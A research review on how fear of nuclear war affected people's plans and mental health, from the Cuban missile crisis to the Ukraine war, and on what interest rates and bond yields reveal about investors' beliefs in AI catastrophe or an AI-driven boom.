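By the early 1980s, many teenagers worried about nuclear war, and some researchers asked whether this affected their plans. In spring 1984, Gallup surveyed 514 Americans aged 13 to 18. 49% said the possibility of nuclear war had some influence on their plans for the future, and 25% called the influence serious (Beardslee 1986, *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*). In a survey of more than a thousand Toronto students that year, 24% said the threat made them want, at least to some degree, to live in the present and stop thinking about the future.

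The most direct evidence on plans for children in Beardslee's review comes from interviews with 31 teenagers around Boston. A few had decided not to have children because of the threat of nuclear war, and others planned to move away from cities. The interviews show that some young people thought this way, but the sample is too small and local to show how many did.

Even a large survey would have had trouble measuring the effect, because it is easy to say that a serious danger influences one's plans. In a recent Polish survey of 1,092 people, *Determinants of fertility intentions in a low-fertility region of Central Europe*, 32.3% said that the war in Ukraine influenced their decisions about having children. A yes could mean that they wanted fewer children, wanted them later, or had only thought about the war when deciding. Questions about AI and plans for children have the same weakness.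 It would be better to ask people how many children they want and how likely they think war is, without suggesting a connection, and then compare the answers.

Teenagers' plans also change a lot before they become parents. Beardslee noted in 1986 that there was little evidence on how young people's attitudes to the nuclear threat affected their behaviour, and no published study seems to have followed them long enough to record whether they had children. *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* followed a group of adolescents for five years, but it examined their mental health, and five years would have been too short to tell who stayed childless anyway.

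Survey and birth data put a rough limit on how many women could have stayed childless because they feared nuclear war. In a 1982 national survey of high-school seniors, 36% of girls agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be everyone's fate within their lifetime. About a fifth of American women born in the mid-1960s had no children by their early forties. Even if all the childless women had been among the girls who agreed, more than four in ten of those girls must have become mothers. The true share was surely much higher, since women had many other reasons for not having children.

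Better data may already exist. The University of Michigan researchers who ran the 1982 survey kept surveying some members of each class as adults, with questions that included their families. Comparing the pessimistic students with the rest would show whether they had fewer children or had them later. The comparison would need to control for education, because students who did not plan to attend college were more pessimistic about the future, and Americans without a degree tend to have more children and have them younger. Without that control, expecting annihilation could appear to lead people to have more children.

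## Worry and mental health

People who changed nothing about their savings, homes or family plans could still have lost sleep over nuclear war. The best evidence on a short alarm is a survey of the same people before the Cuban missile crisis and as it ended. They worried about the bomb far more than before, but they were hardly more anxious and no less happy. The evidence on fear that lasts for years is weaker. Many teenagers of the 1980s worried about nuclear war. In a Finnish study, teenagers who feared it every week were more likely than others to show signs of mental disorder five years later, but they may have been more vulnerable to begin with.

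### Before and after the Cuban crisis

In March 1962, NORC tried out a questionnaire on happiness and mental health in four Illinois communities. When the missile crisis began that October, NORC's researchers realised that they could use the March answers as a baseline, and sent interviewers back to the most prosperous and the most economically depressed of the four. *In the Shadows of the Bomb* (Caplovitz 1963) compares the answers that the same 547 people gave in March and between 27 October and 4 November. Most of the questions covered the previous week.

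| | March 1962 (%) | October 1962 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about money | 88 | 75 |
| Worried about their health | 68 | 52 |
| Worried about the atomic bomb or fallout | 28 | over 56 |
| High score for symptoms of anxiety | 42 | 42 |
| High score for bad feelings | 40 | 39 |
| High score for good feelings | 39 | 26 |
| Trouble with sleep (men aged 25 to 49) | 33 | 39 |
| Very happy | 23 | 28 |
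| Not too happy | 16 | 12 |

The crisis changed what people thought about. The share who worried often about the bomb rose fourfold, while worry about each of the nine personal topics on the list fell. Caplovitz suggests that the crisis took people's minds off their own troubles. This is plausible, especially since the question was about which topics had been "on your mind", which measures attention as much as distress. But people often report fewer problems the second time they answer the same questionnaire. That could explain some of the fall and could also have hidden a small rise in anxiety.

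The symptoms of anxiety were mostly physical, such as headaches, dizziness, muscle twitches and a rapid heartbeat. Nervousness increased the most, but headaches and rapid heartbeats became slightly less common. NORC has sleep data for both dates only for men aged 25 to 49, and the increase in that group was about nine men out of 154. Individuals' answers changed so much between the two dates that the share of people with many symptoms could have risen or fallen by about five percentage points by chance. The panel therefore rules out a large average rise in symptoms between the two weeks people described, but not a small one.

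Most people knew about the crisis and were still mostly calm. Four in five had heard Kennedy's speech, and about as many knew that he had acted because of Soviet missile bases. At the start of the interview, before any question about Cuba, 38% named the crisis as the thing that had bothered them or been on their minds most. Some were terrified. On the Monday after the settlement, a 43-year-old woman told her interviewer, "We're going to be bombed."

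The one clear change in mood was a loss of good feelings, such as excitement, pride in a compliment or pleasure in an achievement. The approach of winter is at least as likely an explanation as Cuba. Among people who had many good feelings in March, 28% of those most worried about Cuba had a low score for good feelings in October, compared with 13% of the others, which suggests that the crisis played a part. But among people who had few good feelings in March, the worried were slightly more likely than the others to have gained some. People interviewed in the last four days, when the danger was over, had also lost almost as many good feelings as people interviewed in the first two.

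### Why the October interviews alone would have misled

In the October interviews, people questioned in the first two days were less happy than those questioned later, and had fewer good feelings and more bad ones. These interviews alone would suggest that fear during the crisis had depressed people and the American success had then cheered them up.

But the people interviewed first had already been less happy in March. Interviewers reached older and poorer people sooner because they were easier to find at home. Only 45% of those interviewed in the first two days had finished high school, compared with 63% of those interviewed in the last four. Caplovitz notes that happiness rises with social status, which probably explains most of the pattern.

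Anxious people were more likely to worry about Cuba, but there is no sign that the worry made people anxious. In October, 46% of the people who were most worried about Cuba had many symptoms of anxiety, compared with 39% of the others. In March, before anyone had heard of the missiles, the figures for the same two groups were 48% and 35%. On their own, the October interviews would also have wrongly suggested that the crisis caused the gap.

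The March interviews are an imperfect baseline, as Caplovitz admits. They took place seven months earlier, in a different season, and nobody knows whether March 1962 was typical for these people. If headaches and low spirits are more common at the end of winter, the change of season could have hidden an increase caused by the crisis. The two communities were also small and Midwestern, and people in Florida or New York may have been much more frightened.

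The dates of the interviews are a bigger problem. Nearly half took place between 1 and 4 November. For people interviewed on 1 November, the past week included three days of the standoff and four days of relief, and by 4 November it included none of the standoff. Only 76 people were interviewed in the first two days, and the Soviet government backed down on the second. With so few people, even a ten-point rise in the share with many symptoms could be due to chance. So the panel is good evidence that the crisis did not leave most people anxious or unhappy a few days later, but it can't show how they felt at its height.

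Worry about Cuba itself faded more slowly than the danger did. The share of people Caplovitz counted as highly worried fell by only ten percentage points between the first two days and the last four. Nearly all of that decline was among people with more education, higher incomes or better jobs. He expected that they had calmed down because they followed the news more closely, but the people who knew most about the crisis were more worried than the others throughout.

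### Teenagers in the 1980s

A week is too short to show how years of fear affect people. Researchers studying those longer-term effects mostly looked at children and teenagers, who had lived under the threat of nuclear war all their lives.

Between 1978 and 1980, Beardslee and his fellow psychiatrist John Mack gave questionnaires to 1,143 students at high schools in three American cities. Asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, some students wrote about dead wildlife, cancer and the end of the world. Most students were concerned about at least some aspect of nuclear war. But Beardslee later acknowledged that the schools were not a representative sample, and that students could tell what the psychiatrists were interested in because every question was about nuclear matters.

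The psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn were harsher, and attacked the whole field. Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* reports their view that most of the studies came from "amateurs in the field of survey work" and served a political purpose. Their criticism is partly fair to the first studies, but later researchers hid the question about nuclear war among many other questions. The table gives some of the results that Beardslee reviewed.

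| Place | Who answered | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 6,851 people aged 12 to 18 | Name three main fears | 81% named war |
| Toronto | Over 1,000 students | Name three main worries | 51% named war and peace |
| California | 913 students aged 11 to 19 | Rate 20 possible worries | 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war |
| Chicago | 356 high-school juniors | Answer a general question about world problems | About 20% mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy |
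| Soviet Union | 293 children at two summer camps | Rate possible worries | Almost 90% found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing |

Leading questions can't explain the Finnish result. The questionnaire was mainly about health, it reached a proper sample by post, and young people named their fears before any question about war. But people can easily name war as a main fear without suffering from it. Only a small group of the Finns said the threat affected their daily lives. In Toronto, half the students named war as a main worry, but only 8% felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day. The Californians worried more about their parents dying, and about getting bad grades, than about nuclear war.

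The Soviet figures are the least reliable, because one of the two camps was for children chosen for their achievements, and nearly all the children had taken part in official peace education. The Soviet children were more worried than the American children but also more hopeful. Three-quarters thought a nuclear war could be prevented, compared with a quarter of the Americans. Their answers may reflect what they had learned at school as much as what they felt.

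Expectations of war were also common in a much larger American survey. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues* reports that half of 10,720 high-school students in New Jersey felt anxious about an accidental war, and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear explosion. Their answers were similar across types of school and economic backgrounds. In a national survey from 1982, 46% of black high-school seniors expected annihilation within their lifetime, compared with 34% of white seniors. Both surveys are evidence against the psychiatrist Robert Coles's conclusion, based on interviews, that the fear was largely confined to the children of rich parents in the anti-nuclear movement.

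That national survey is part of Monitoring the Future, the University of Michigan's yearly study of high-school seniors, which gives the best picture of how the worry changed. It uses a random sample of schools and includes nuclear war in a list of national problems. Between 1976 and 1982, the share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% to 31%, and girls' answers changed similarly. The next table gives the share of seniors who worried about each problem sometimes or often in later years, from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems*.

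| Class of | Nuclear war (%) | Crime and violence (%) | Economic problems (%) | Pollution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 66.2 | 49.1 |
| 1986 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 60.6 | 44.2 |
| 1989 | 52.4 | 86.3 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| 1991 | 41.5 | 88.1 | 63.9 | 72.1 |
| 1993 | 28.8 | 90.8 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| 1996 | 21.6 | 90.1 | 57.9 | 62.9 |

Worry about nuclear war among high school seniors fell by more than two-thirds in twelve years. Their worry about crime and pollution rose, so they had not become less worried in general. The wording of the survey question never changed, so rewording cannot explain the fall. Among both seniors and adults, worry about nuclear war began to fall before the Berlin Wall came down. Even in 1984, more seniors worried about crime than about nuclear war.

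If worry about nuclear war seriously damaged teenagers' mental health, a rise and fall of this size should have left some trace in national statistics, most obviously in the suicide rate. Among Americans aged 15 to 19, that rate rose from about 8.5 per 100,000 in 1980 to about 11 in 1990. But by 1990 worry about nuclear war had fallen by a third from its 1984 level, so the two moved in opposite directions for several years. This is a crude test, because suicide has many causes and most distress does not end in suicide. Beardslee wrote in 1986 that no study had shown serious psychological harm from the nuclear threat, and that no large study had tried to.

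### Concern and despair

Studies of individual teenagers seem to contradict each other. In California, the most worried students had higher self-esteem and were better adjusted than the rest. In Toronto, students who were afraid every day felt they had more political influence than the others did. But research that Fiske reviewed linked nuclear anxiety to low self-esteem, drug use and a lack of support from other people.

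*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* uses answers to the Monitoring the Future survey to separate concern about nuclear war from despair about it, and finds almost no correlation between the two. Concerned students took more interest in government, believed more strongly that they could influence politics and cared more about other social problems. Students who despaired had lower self-esteem, felt alienated from politics, behaved worse and showed more signs of poor mental health.

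So a survey that measures only how much people worry groups well-adjusted people who follow the news with unhappy people who expect the worst. If worry becomes more common because more people are following the news, mental health doesn't necessarily get worse. *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, which uses the same survey, describes young people as learning to cope with the threat as they became more aware of it.

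Despair is the attitude that could plausibly do harm, but the correlation doesn't show that it did, because a depressed teenager is likely to be pessimistic about everything, including the future of mankind. The low correlation between concern and despair is some evidence for this explanation. If thinking about nuclear war drove people to despair, the most concerned students should have despaired more than the others.

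People also disagreed about whether adults should discuss the bomb with children. Commentary argued that adults easily pass on their own fear, so lessons meant to calm children might frighten them. More recently, a paper described in the University of Sheffield's *New Study Reveals the Depth of Children’s Nuclear Anxiety* argues instead that silence can make children more anxious because it leaves them to interpret frightening images alone. In California, half the students had never discussed nuclear war with their parents, and the most worried had discussed it more than the others. Talking may have worried them, or worried children may have been more likely to bring it up.

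The NORC panel somewhat supports the second explanation, at least for adults. Of the people who had talked to others about Cuba, 41% said it made them feel better and only 5% said it made them feel worse. The people most worried about Cuba had also talked about it more than the others. If talking rarely makes people feel worse, the most worried people probably talked because they were worried.

### The Finnish follow-up

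The strongest evidence of lasting harm comes from Finland. For *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, Kari Poikolainen and colleagues asked about 1,500 students at ten high schools how often they had feared nuclear war in the previous four weeks. The survey ran from 4 December 1990 to 16 January 1991, the day before the American-led attack on Iraqi forces began. Just under half of the students agreed to give their names for a follow-up, and 92% of those answered a second questionnaire in 1995.

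That second questionnaire included the General Health Questionnaire, a standard test that covers strain, low mood, sleeplessness and loss of confidence. Poikolainen and colleagues counted anyone who scored 5 or more as having a probable common mental disorder. They excluded people who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier, which left 626 people.

| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | Scored 5 or more in 1995 (%) | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
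|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24 | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32 | 1.35 (0.88–2.05) |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42 | 2.01 (1.26–3.21) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of having a disorder, meaning the number of people with it divided by the number without it. When a disorder is this common, doubling the odds less than doubles the risk. If 24% of people have it, for example, the share rises to about 39%.

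The odds ratio for weekly fear was 2.27 before any adjustment. Poikolainen and colleagues tested many other factors that might explain it, including depression, self-esteem, stressful events, physical symptoms and social class. They kept the two that still predicted disorder, an anxious temperament and an "immature defence style" (a habit of handling stress by denial, blaming others or acting out). Controlling for both lowered the odds ratio only slightly, to 2.01. They concluded that hidden differences between the students were unlikely to explain much of the remaining association.

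That conclusion is too strong. An anxious temperament was a much stronger predictor than fear of nuclear war, with an odds ratio of 4.48 for the most anxious group. Questionnaires measure temperament imperfectly, and dividing people into three broad groups loses more information. Within the most anxious group, the students who feared nuclear war every week were probably more anxious than the rest, and controlling for the group does not remove that difference. In the NORC panel, too, anxious people were more likely to worry about Cuba months later.

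The Finnish students also did not take the General Health Questionnaire at the start, so some of those who scored 5 or more in 1995 might have scored that high in 1990 too. Leaving out people who had already sought treatment only partly solves this problem, because many troubled teenagers never see a professional. And the threshold was low, since 31% of the whole group reached it.

The study would have been more convincing if Poikolainen and colleagues had also asked how often students feared illness, crime or their parents' death. They could then have tested whether fear of nuclear war predicted disorder better than those fears did. If it did not, frequent fear of anything would be the warning sign. The paper's title says that fear of nuclear war increases the risk of disorder, but its conclusion says that this fear may only indicate an underlying vulnerability.

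### Belief, feeling and action

Adults showed fewer signs of distress than teenagers. According to Fiske's review, adults had bleak beliefs about nuclear war, but most told researchers they seldom thought or worried about it. Most also did not write to politicians, sign petitions, or join or give money to campaigns, although 77% wanted both sides to freeze their nuclear arsenals.

Fiske compares the average American to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying and carries on with her normal life. Many psychologists found the public's calm so puzzling that they explained it as denial or numbness. The cancer comparison is misleading, because a patient usually faces the danger within a few years, while a one-in-three chance of nuclear war spread over a lifetime is only about 1% a year. An American man in his mid-fifties at the time had roughly the same yearly risk of dying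 from any cause, and few men of that age live in dread. Americans who expected a world war within ten years had more reason to worry.

People's mental pictures of nuclear war may also have kept their worry low. In a telephone survey, Fiske and her colleagues found that people described it mostly in abstract terms such as "destruction", and said more about ruined buildings than about injured people. Survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human suffering. Anti-nuclear activists pictured nuclear war more concretely, with people screaming and buildings on fire. But they also thought about it more often, so their concrete pictures may have resulted from their interest rather than caused it.

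Activists differed most clearly from everyone else in believing they could help prevent a war, though they did not think they could survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought they could survive a war but that nobody could prevent it. They considered nuclear war relatively likely but did not report being worried about it. Worry therefore seems to depend on more than how likely people think a disaster is, although research on survivalists is limited.

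Fiske does not think doing nothing was irrational, since one person's letter or donation makes almost no difference to whether a war happens. She also warns that researchers who worry about nuclear war can easily assume that everyone else does too. This is a gentler version of the criticism Adelson and Finn made of the studies of children.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The network had announced it long in advance, so psychologists could question people before and after the broadcast. Fiske draws on dozens of these studies.

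After the film, people thought about nuclear war more often. They became more pessimistic about their chances of surviving an attack, the availability of shelters, food and medical care afterward, and the country's ability to rebuild. In one study, they also felt more hopeless and less eager to survive a nuclear war. Some people, especially those with less education, said they were more worried, but not every study found a change in every emotion.

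People thought about nuclear war more after seeing the film, but this had faded after several weeks. The emotional effects lasted at least two weeks, though the studies did not track them for as long. The film had no measurable effect on people's views about arms control or defence spending, or on how likely they thought a nuclear war was. It did not lead to large numbers of letters or calls to the White House or Congress either. Some people called a toll-free number or contacted anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

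In some studies, people who had not watched the film changed in much the same way as those who had, probably because of the enormous publicity and not the film. This makes it hard to find an unaffected group, and comparing viewers with non-viewers would miss most of the effect. Publicity may also have influenced how people felt about the film. One experiment suggested that viewers found it more upsetting because they expected it to be.

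The film changed people's beliefs about what a war would be like, but not about how likely one was. In theory, greater pessimism about survival should be enough to reduce saving, but any effect would have been brief if the new beliefs faded as quickly as people's interest did.

### Hawaii and Ukraine

Researchers had quicker ways of collecting data in later alarms. On 13 January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. They took 38 minutes to send a correction. Until then, people had more reason to expect immediate death than almost any American had during the Cuban crisis.

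*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* sorted Twitter messages by what people were trying to do. During the alert, people tried to understand the warning, passed it on and asked whether it was true. Some wrote that they were terrified, and one described waking up, seeing the alert and calling their parents in tears. Afterwards, people were angry with the officials who had sent the alert and taken so long to correct it.

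The messages show that some people were very frightened, but not how many. People hiding in a bathroom with their children may not have been tweeting, and people elsewhere could post about Hawaii without being in danger. Sorting messages by theme also doesn't show how long anyone's fear lasted. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the same people before the alert and in the weeks after it, as NORC did.

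Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 revived the fear of nuclear war in Europe, and this time the danger lasted more than a week. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, surveyed 3,091 adults between 15 and 21 March. By standard tests, 23.1% probably had depression and 16.0% probably had an anxiety disorder. People with more fear of nuclear war were more likely to be depressed (odds ratio 1.22). The odds ratio for fear of a conventional war was almost the same, at 1.25, so there is no sign that depression was linked to the nuclear threat in particular.

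We can't tell from these figures how much the invasion affected people's mental health. Germany was just coming out of its second pandemic winter, which gave people good reason to be depressed even without the invasion. Hajek and colleagues controlled for many social and health differences between people, but they questioned everyone after the invasion, so they couldn't establish whether the worry or the symptoms came first. In the NORC study's October interviews, worried people also had more symptoms, but the March interviews showed that the symptoms had come first.

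*Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* surveyed Czech university students and found that nearly half were concerned about a nuclear accident because of the war. Nearly a quarter had started to prepare by looking for shelters, buying supplies or learning how to protect themselves. That is about twice the share of Americans who had prepared for an attack by early 1963. But looking up the nearest shelter takes little effort, and students who feared an accident at a Ukrainian power station were preparing for something much easier to survive than a nuclear war. Students who were more afraid of nuclear war again had higher scores for depression and anxiety. Those who followed the news more closely were only slightly more afraid.

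### Weeks and years

The evidence on alarms that last days or weeks is fairly consistent. The Cuban missile crisis and the film *The Day After* both made people think much more about nuclear war, but the crisis had little effect on most people's mood, and the film's effects were mostly temporary. A small minority may have suffered badly without changing the averages, and those most at risk were probably people who were already anxious. A health service expecting another such alarm would do better to look after existing patients than to prepare for a wave of new ones.

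Fear that lasts for years could have different effects, because people might get used to it or be worn down by it. The Finnish study comes closest to testing this, but it measured fear only once, during a tense few weeks, so it can't show whether the students stayed afraid. Even if the link it found is entirely causal, removing weekly fear of nuclear war would have lowered the share of students who reached the threshold for a disorder only from 31% to about 27.5%. Across a whole country, that difference would still be many unhappy people, but far fewer than the number who told pollsters they expected a war.

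To settle the question, researchers would need to measure fear and mental health in the same people every year or two, while fear across the country rose and fell. They could then check which changed first, and whether people recovered when they stopped being afraid. The late 1980s would have been ideal, since fear of war fell quickly for reasons unrelated to anyone's temperament.

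## What interest rates and share prices show about belief in AI catastrophe

Long-term interest rates suggest that most investors do not expect AI to kill everyone soon. But they can't rule out a more moderate fear, because even a 10% chance of annihilation over thirty years should raise rates by only about 0.4 percentage points. American real rates have risen by more than a percentage point since 2022, but heavy borrowing, some of it by companies building AI, and an inflation shock are more likely causes than fear.

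### The argument from low rates

In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that markets did not expect transformative AI for at least thirty to fifty years. By their definition, such AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it would either make people far richer or kill them. People who expect either outcome have little reason to save now, so interest rates should rise in both cases. Yet the American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%.

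They based the argument on the Ramsey rule, a simpler version of Barro's interest-rate formula:

$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\rho$ includes the yearly chance of death, and $\sigma$ is people's willingness to shift consumption over time. If $\rho$ is 1% and $\sigma$ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common benchmark for an AI boom, gives 31%. No real rate in the paper's data was ever above 5%.

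The 31% applies only if everyone is certain of the boom. Suppose instead that lenders see some chance of a boom so large that a dollar repaid in thirty years would be almost worthless to them. They would then care mainly about the futures without a boom, just as lenders who fear annihilation care only about the futures in which they survive. The table shows how much either belief should raise a 30-year real rate that would otherwise be 3%.

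| Chance of annihilation, or of such a boom, within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 75% | 4.9 |
| 90% | 8.2 |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors did not think either outcome was nearly certain, but they are poor evidence about smaller risks. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. If every investor had agreed, the 30-year rate would have been at most about 0.4 percentage points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from its ordinary movements.

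### Evidence on growth and mortality

In an academic version of the argument, Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. In countries that sell inflation-linked bonds, real rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected growth. In a larger sample, where they had to subtract inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields to estimate real rates, the figure was only 0.19 points. They put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, which gave an average of 0.53 points.

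Expected growth and real interest rates are probably linked, but only weakly. Expected growth explained at most 27% of the differences in real rates, and about 1% in the larger sample. The weakness matters because the argument from low rates requires some idea of what rates would have been without AI. If ageing populations and other forces would have pushed the American 30-year rate to zero in 2022, a rate of 1.6% could have reflected substantial fear of AI.

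The evidence on mortality comes from people who learned they were likely to live longer or die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them they would probably live longer than they thought. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

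These studies support the first step of the argument, that people who expect to die sooner save and invest less. But people who expect to live longer also save because they have a longer old age to pay for, and that has little to do with extinction. And one person's early death doesn't move a country's interest rate. In the original post, Chow and colleagues wrote that they had found essentially no evidence on how existential risk affects real rates.

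The post and its academic version make very little use of the nuclear studies. The post mentions that people who feared nuclear war saved less, but says the research has "severe limitations" for its purposes. The 2023 draft of the academic version says that people who saw a higher risk of war saved more, which looks like a slip, since Slemrod and Russett found less saving. The draft also points out that even a full nuclear war need not kill everyone, so the Cold War may be a better guide to survivable catastrophes than to extinction. Hendershott and Peek's estimate for Treasury bills is the most direct evidence that fear of annihilation raises interest rates, but it is too fragile to settle the question.

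### Who would make the trade?

Most people with money may never have thought seriously about AI catastrophe. If so, low rates show only that few investors believe in it, not whether the belief is right. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accept this possibility. They argue that if markets are wrong, anyone who knows better can profit, and they estimated that the mistake in the Treasury market alone would easily be $1 trillion. That gives well-informed traders a reason to correct the price, but a small group of believers may not have enough money and credit to move such a large market.

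The trade is also risky for someone who expects extinction. He could sell borrowed 30-year bonds, betting that real rates will rise. If the real rate went from 3% to 4%, a bond that makes a single payment after thirty years would lose about 25% of its value, and he would make a large profit. But he benefits only if other investors come to share his fear, and so push rates up, while there is still time to spend the money. Someone who bets on an AI boom can profit once the growth arrives, even if other investors didn't expect it. Interest rates should therefore reveal an expected boom more reliably than an expected extinction.

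A person who expects to die in an AI catastrophe can profit from that belief without convincing anyone else, by borrowing cheaply and spending the money now. Critics doubt that people behave like this, and someone who isn't certain he will die has a sensible reason not to. He may prefer to plan for the futures in which he survives, since he will have to repay his debts only in those.

The theory predicts that people who fear a catastrophe will save less, not that they will stop saving. Interest rates could rise without any wild spending if millions of people each put slightly less into their pensions. Some people who fear AI may give money to those trying to prevent a catastrophe, which also leaves them less to save. Harold Camping's followers, who were certain of the date of Judgment Day, refused money payable after it, but it is harder to know whether people with moderate fears adjust their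 saving at all.

### Booms, extinction and share prices

If long-term rates did jump, we still couldn't tell whether investors expected abundance or death, because both push rates up. Share prices might seem to separate the two, but Chow and colleagues give several reasons why they don't:

- Governments might seize the profits from transformative AI, or AI companies might give them away.
- The companies that benefit most might not be listed on a stock exchange.
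- Faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If people are unwilling to shift consumption over time, the second effect is larger and share prices fall.

Investors may seriously fear extinction and still pay high prices for AI companies, because investors who expect everyone to die have no reason to prefer cash to shares. The same was true during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

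A more basic objection is that an AI boom might not raise interest rates. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that AI could bring much better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy something wonderful in 2040 that nobody can buy today, people have a reason to save it, which would hold rates down. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect, but note that the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

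Inequality could also keep rates low. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who models an economy in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds may lose their wages and want to save more. If Maresca is right, investors could expect a boom even when rates are low. They could also fear extinction, if the expected boom offsets that fear's effect on rates.

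### Saving to own the machines

An earlier model by the same economist shows that people might save much more before transformative AI while interest rates also rise. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives. Workers' former wages then go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households get a larger share. In the baseline, a household with 10% more wealth on that day permanently gets 10% more AI labour.

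Each household therefore saves heavily to get ahead of the others. Because they all do this, none gains a larger share, and they all give up consumption for nothing. The saving rate starts at around 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

So much saving would normally push interest rates down, but in this model they rise because only capital, such as shares in a business, gives its owner a claim on future AI labour. Suppose capital earns 2% a year, and the chance of a larger share of AI labour is worth another 8%. Nobody will then lend money for less than 10%, because a lender gives up both. The table shows first-year interest rates under two sets of forecasts of when AI will arrive, one based on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates and the other on the forecasting site Metaculus.

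| Forecast | Does wealth decide who controls AI? | One-year rate (%) | 30-year rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.05 | 7.21 |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.85 | 12.22 |
| Metaculus | No | 3.07 | 5.66 |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.34 | 12.47 |

The rows marked "No" correspond to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's model without extinction. In that model, people save less because they expect to be rich, and they even run down their capital for the first five to twelve years.

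During the Cold War, savings might have helped a family get through a survivable war, but a larger bank account would not have entitled its owner to a larger share of whatever came afterwards. If AI comes to look like a contest for control of the economy, people may save more to secure a larger share, even as they become more afraid of AI, so a high saving rate would be poor evidence that they were calm.

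The model leaves out extinction, which would make a share of AI labour worthless. It also assumes all households start with the same wealth and hold the same beliefs, and that the total supply of AI labour is fixed. If people could build more AI, they would have less reason to compete for shares of it. These simplifications make the size of the effect less believable than its direction.

### Bond yields when new models come out

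Researchers can check how interest rates respond to news about AI, rather than whether they are high or low. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is an event study of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It measures changes in American government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, and also over a shorter window of 15 days on each side.

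Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before an AI model's release and lasted about six weeks. Some outsiders had early access to the models, which might explain why yields moved before release.

To check whether the declines were due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and compared the results. After adjustment for testing many bonds at once, the declines were statistically significant in the shorter window (p = 0.039) but not in the longer one (p = 0.132).

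They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner or later afterwards. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast date closer. Around the other 13, changes in yields were small and statistically insignificant. This pattern makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI.

Yields fell around the releases of new AI models, although news of faster progress should raise long-term rates if investors expect either a boom or extinction. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, to explain the fall. An extreme outcome is either human extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. It is hard to see why a surprisingly capable AI model would make either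 seem less likely.

They also compared ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds to separate changes in the perceived chance of extinction from other changes in belief. Two such bonds that pay out on the same date are equally worthless if everyone is dead by then, so a change in that chance should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. Around model releases, the ratio did change for bonds of nine years or longer, so changes in the fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

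Inequality of the kind in Maresca's later model could explain the falls, as could extra saving by wealthy people whose AI shares have gone up. The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth makes the government's debt safer. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, they calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. However, Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring against an American default, which should have fallen if safer debt were the reason.

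There are also reasons to doubt the result itself. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. If every release had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, the 30 together would have lowered them by three points, yet the American 30-year real rate rose by more than a point between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Either other forces raised it by more than four points, or most of the declines soon reversed or were partly chance. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds another puzzle. According to Andrews and Farboodi, he found that yields rise when developers release models that anyone can download, and fall only when they release models that the public can't download.

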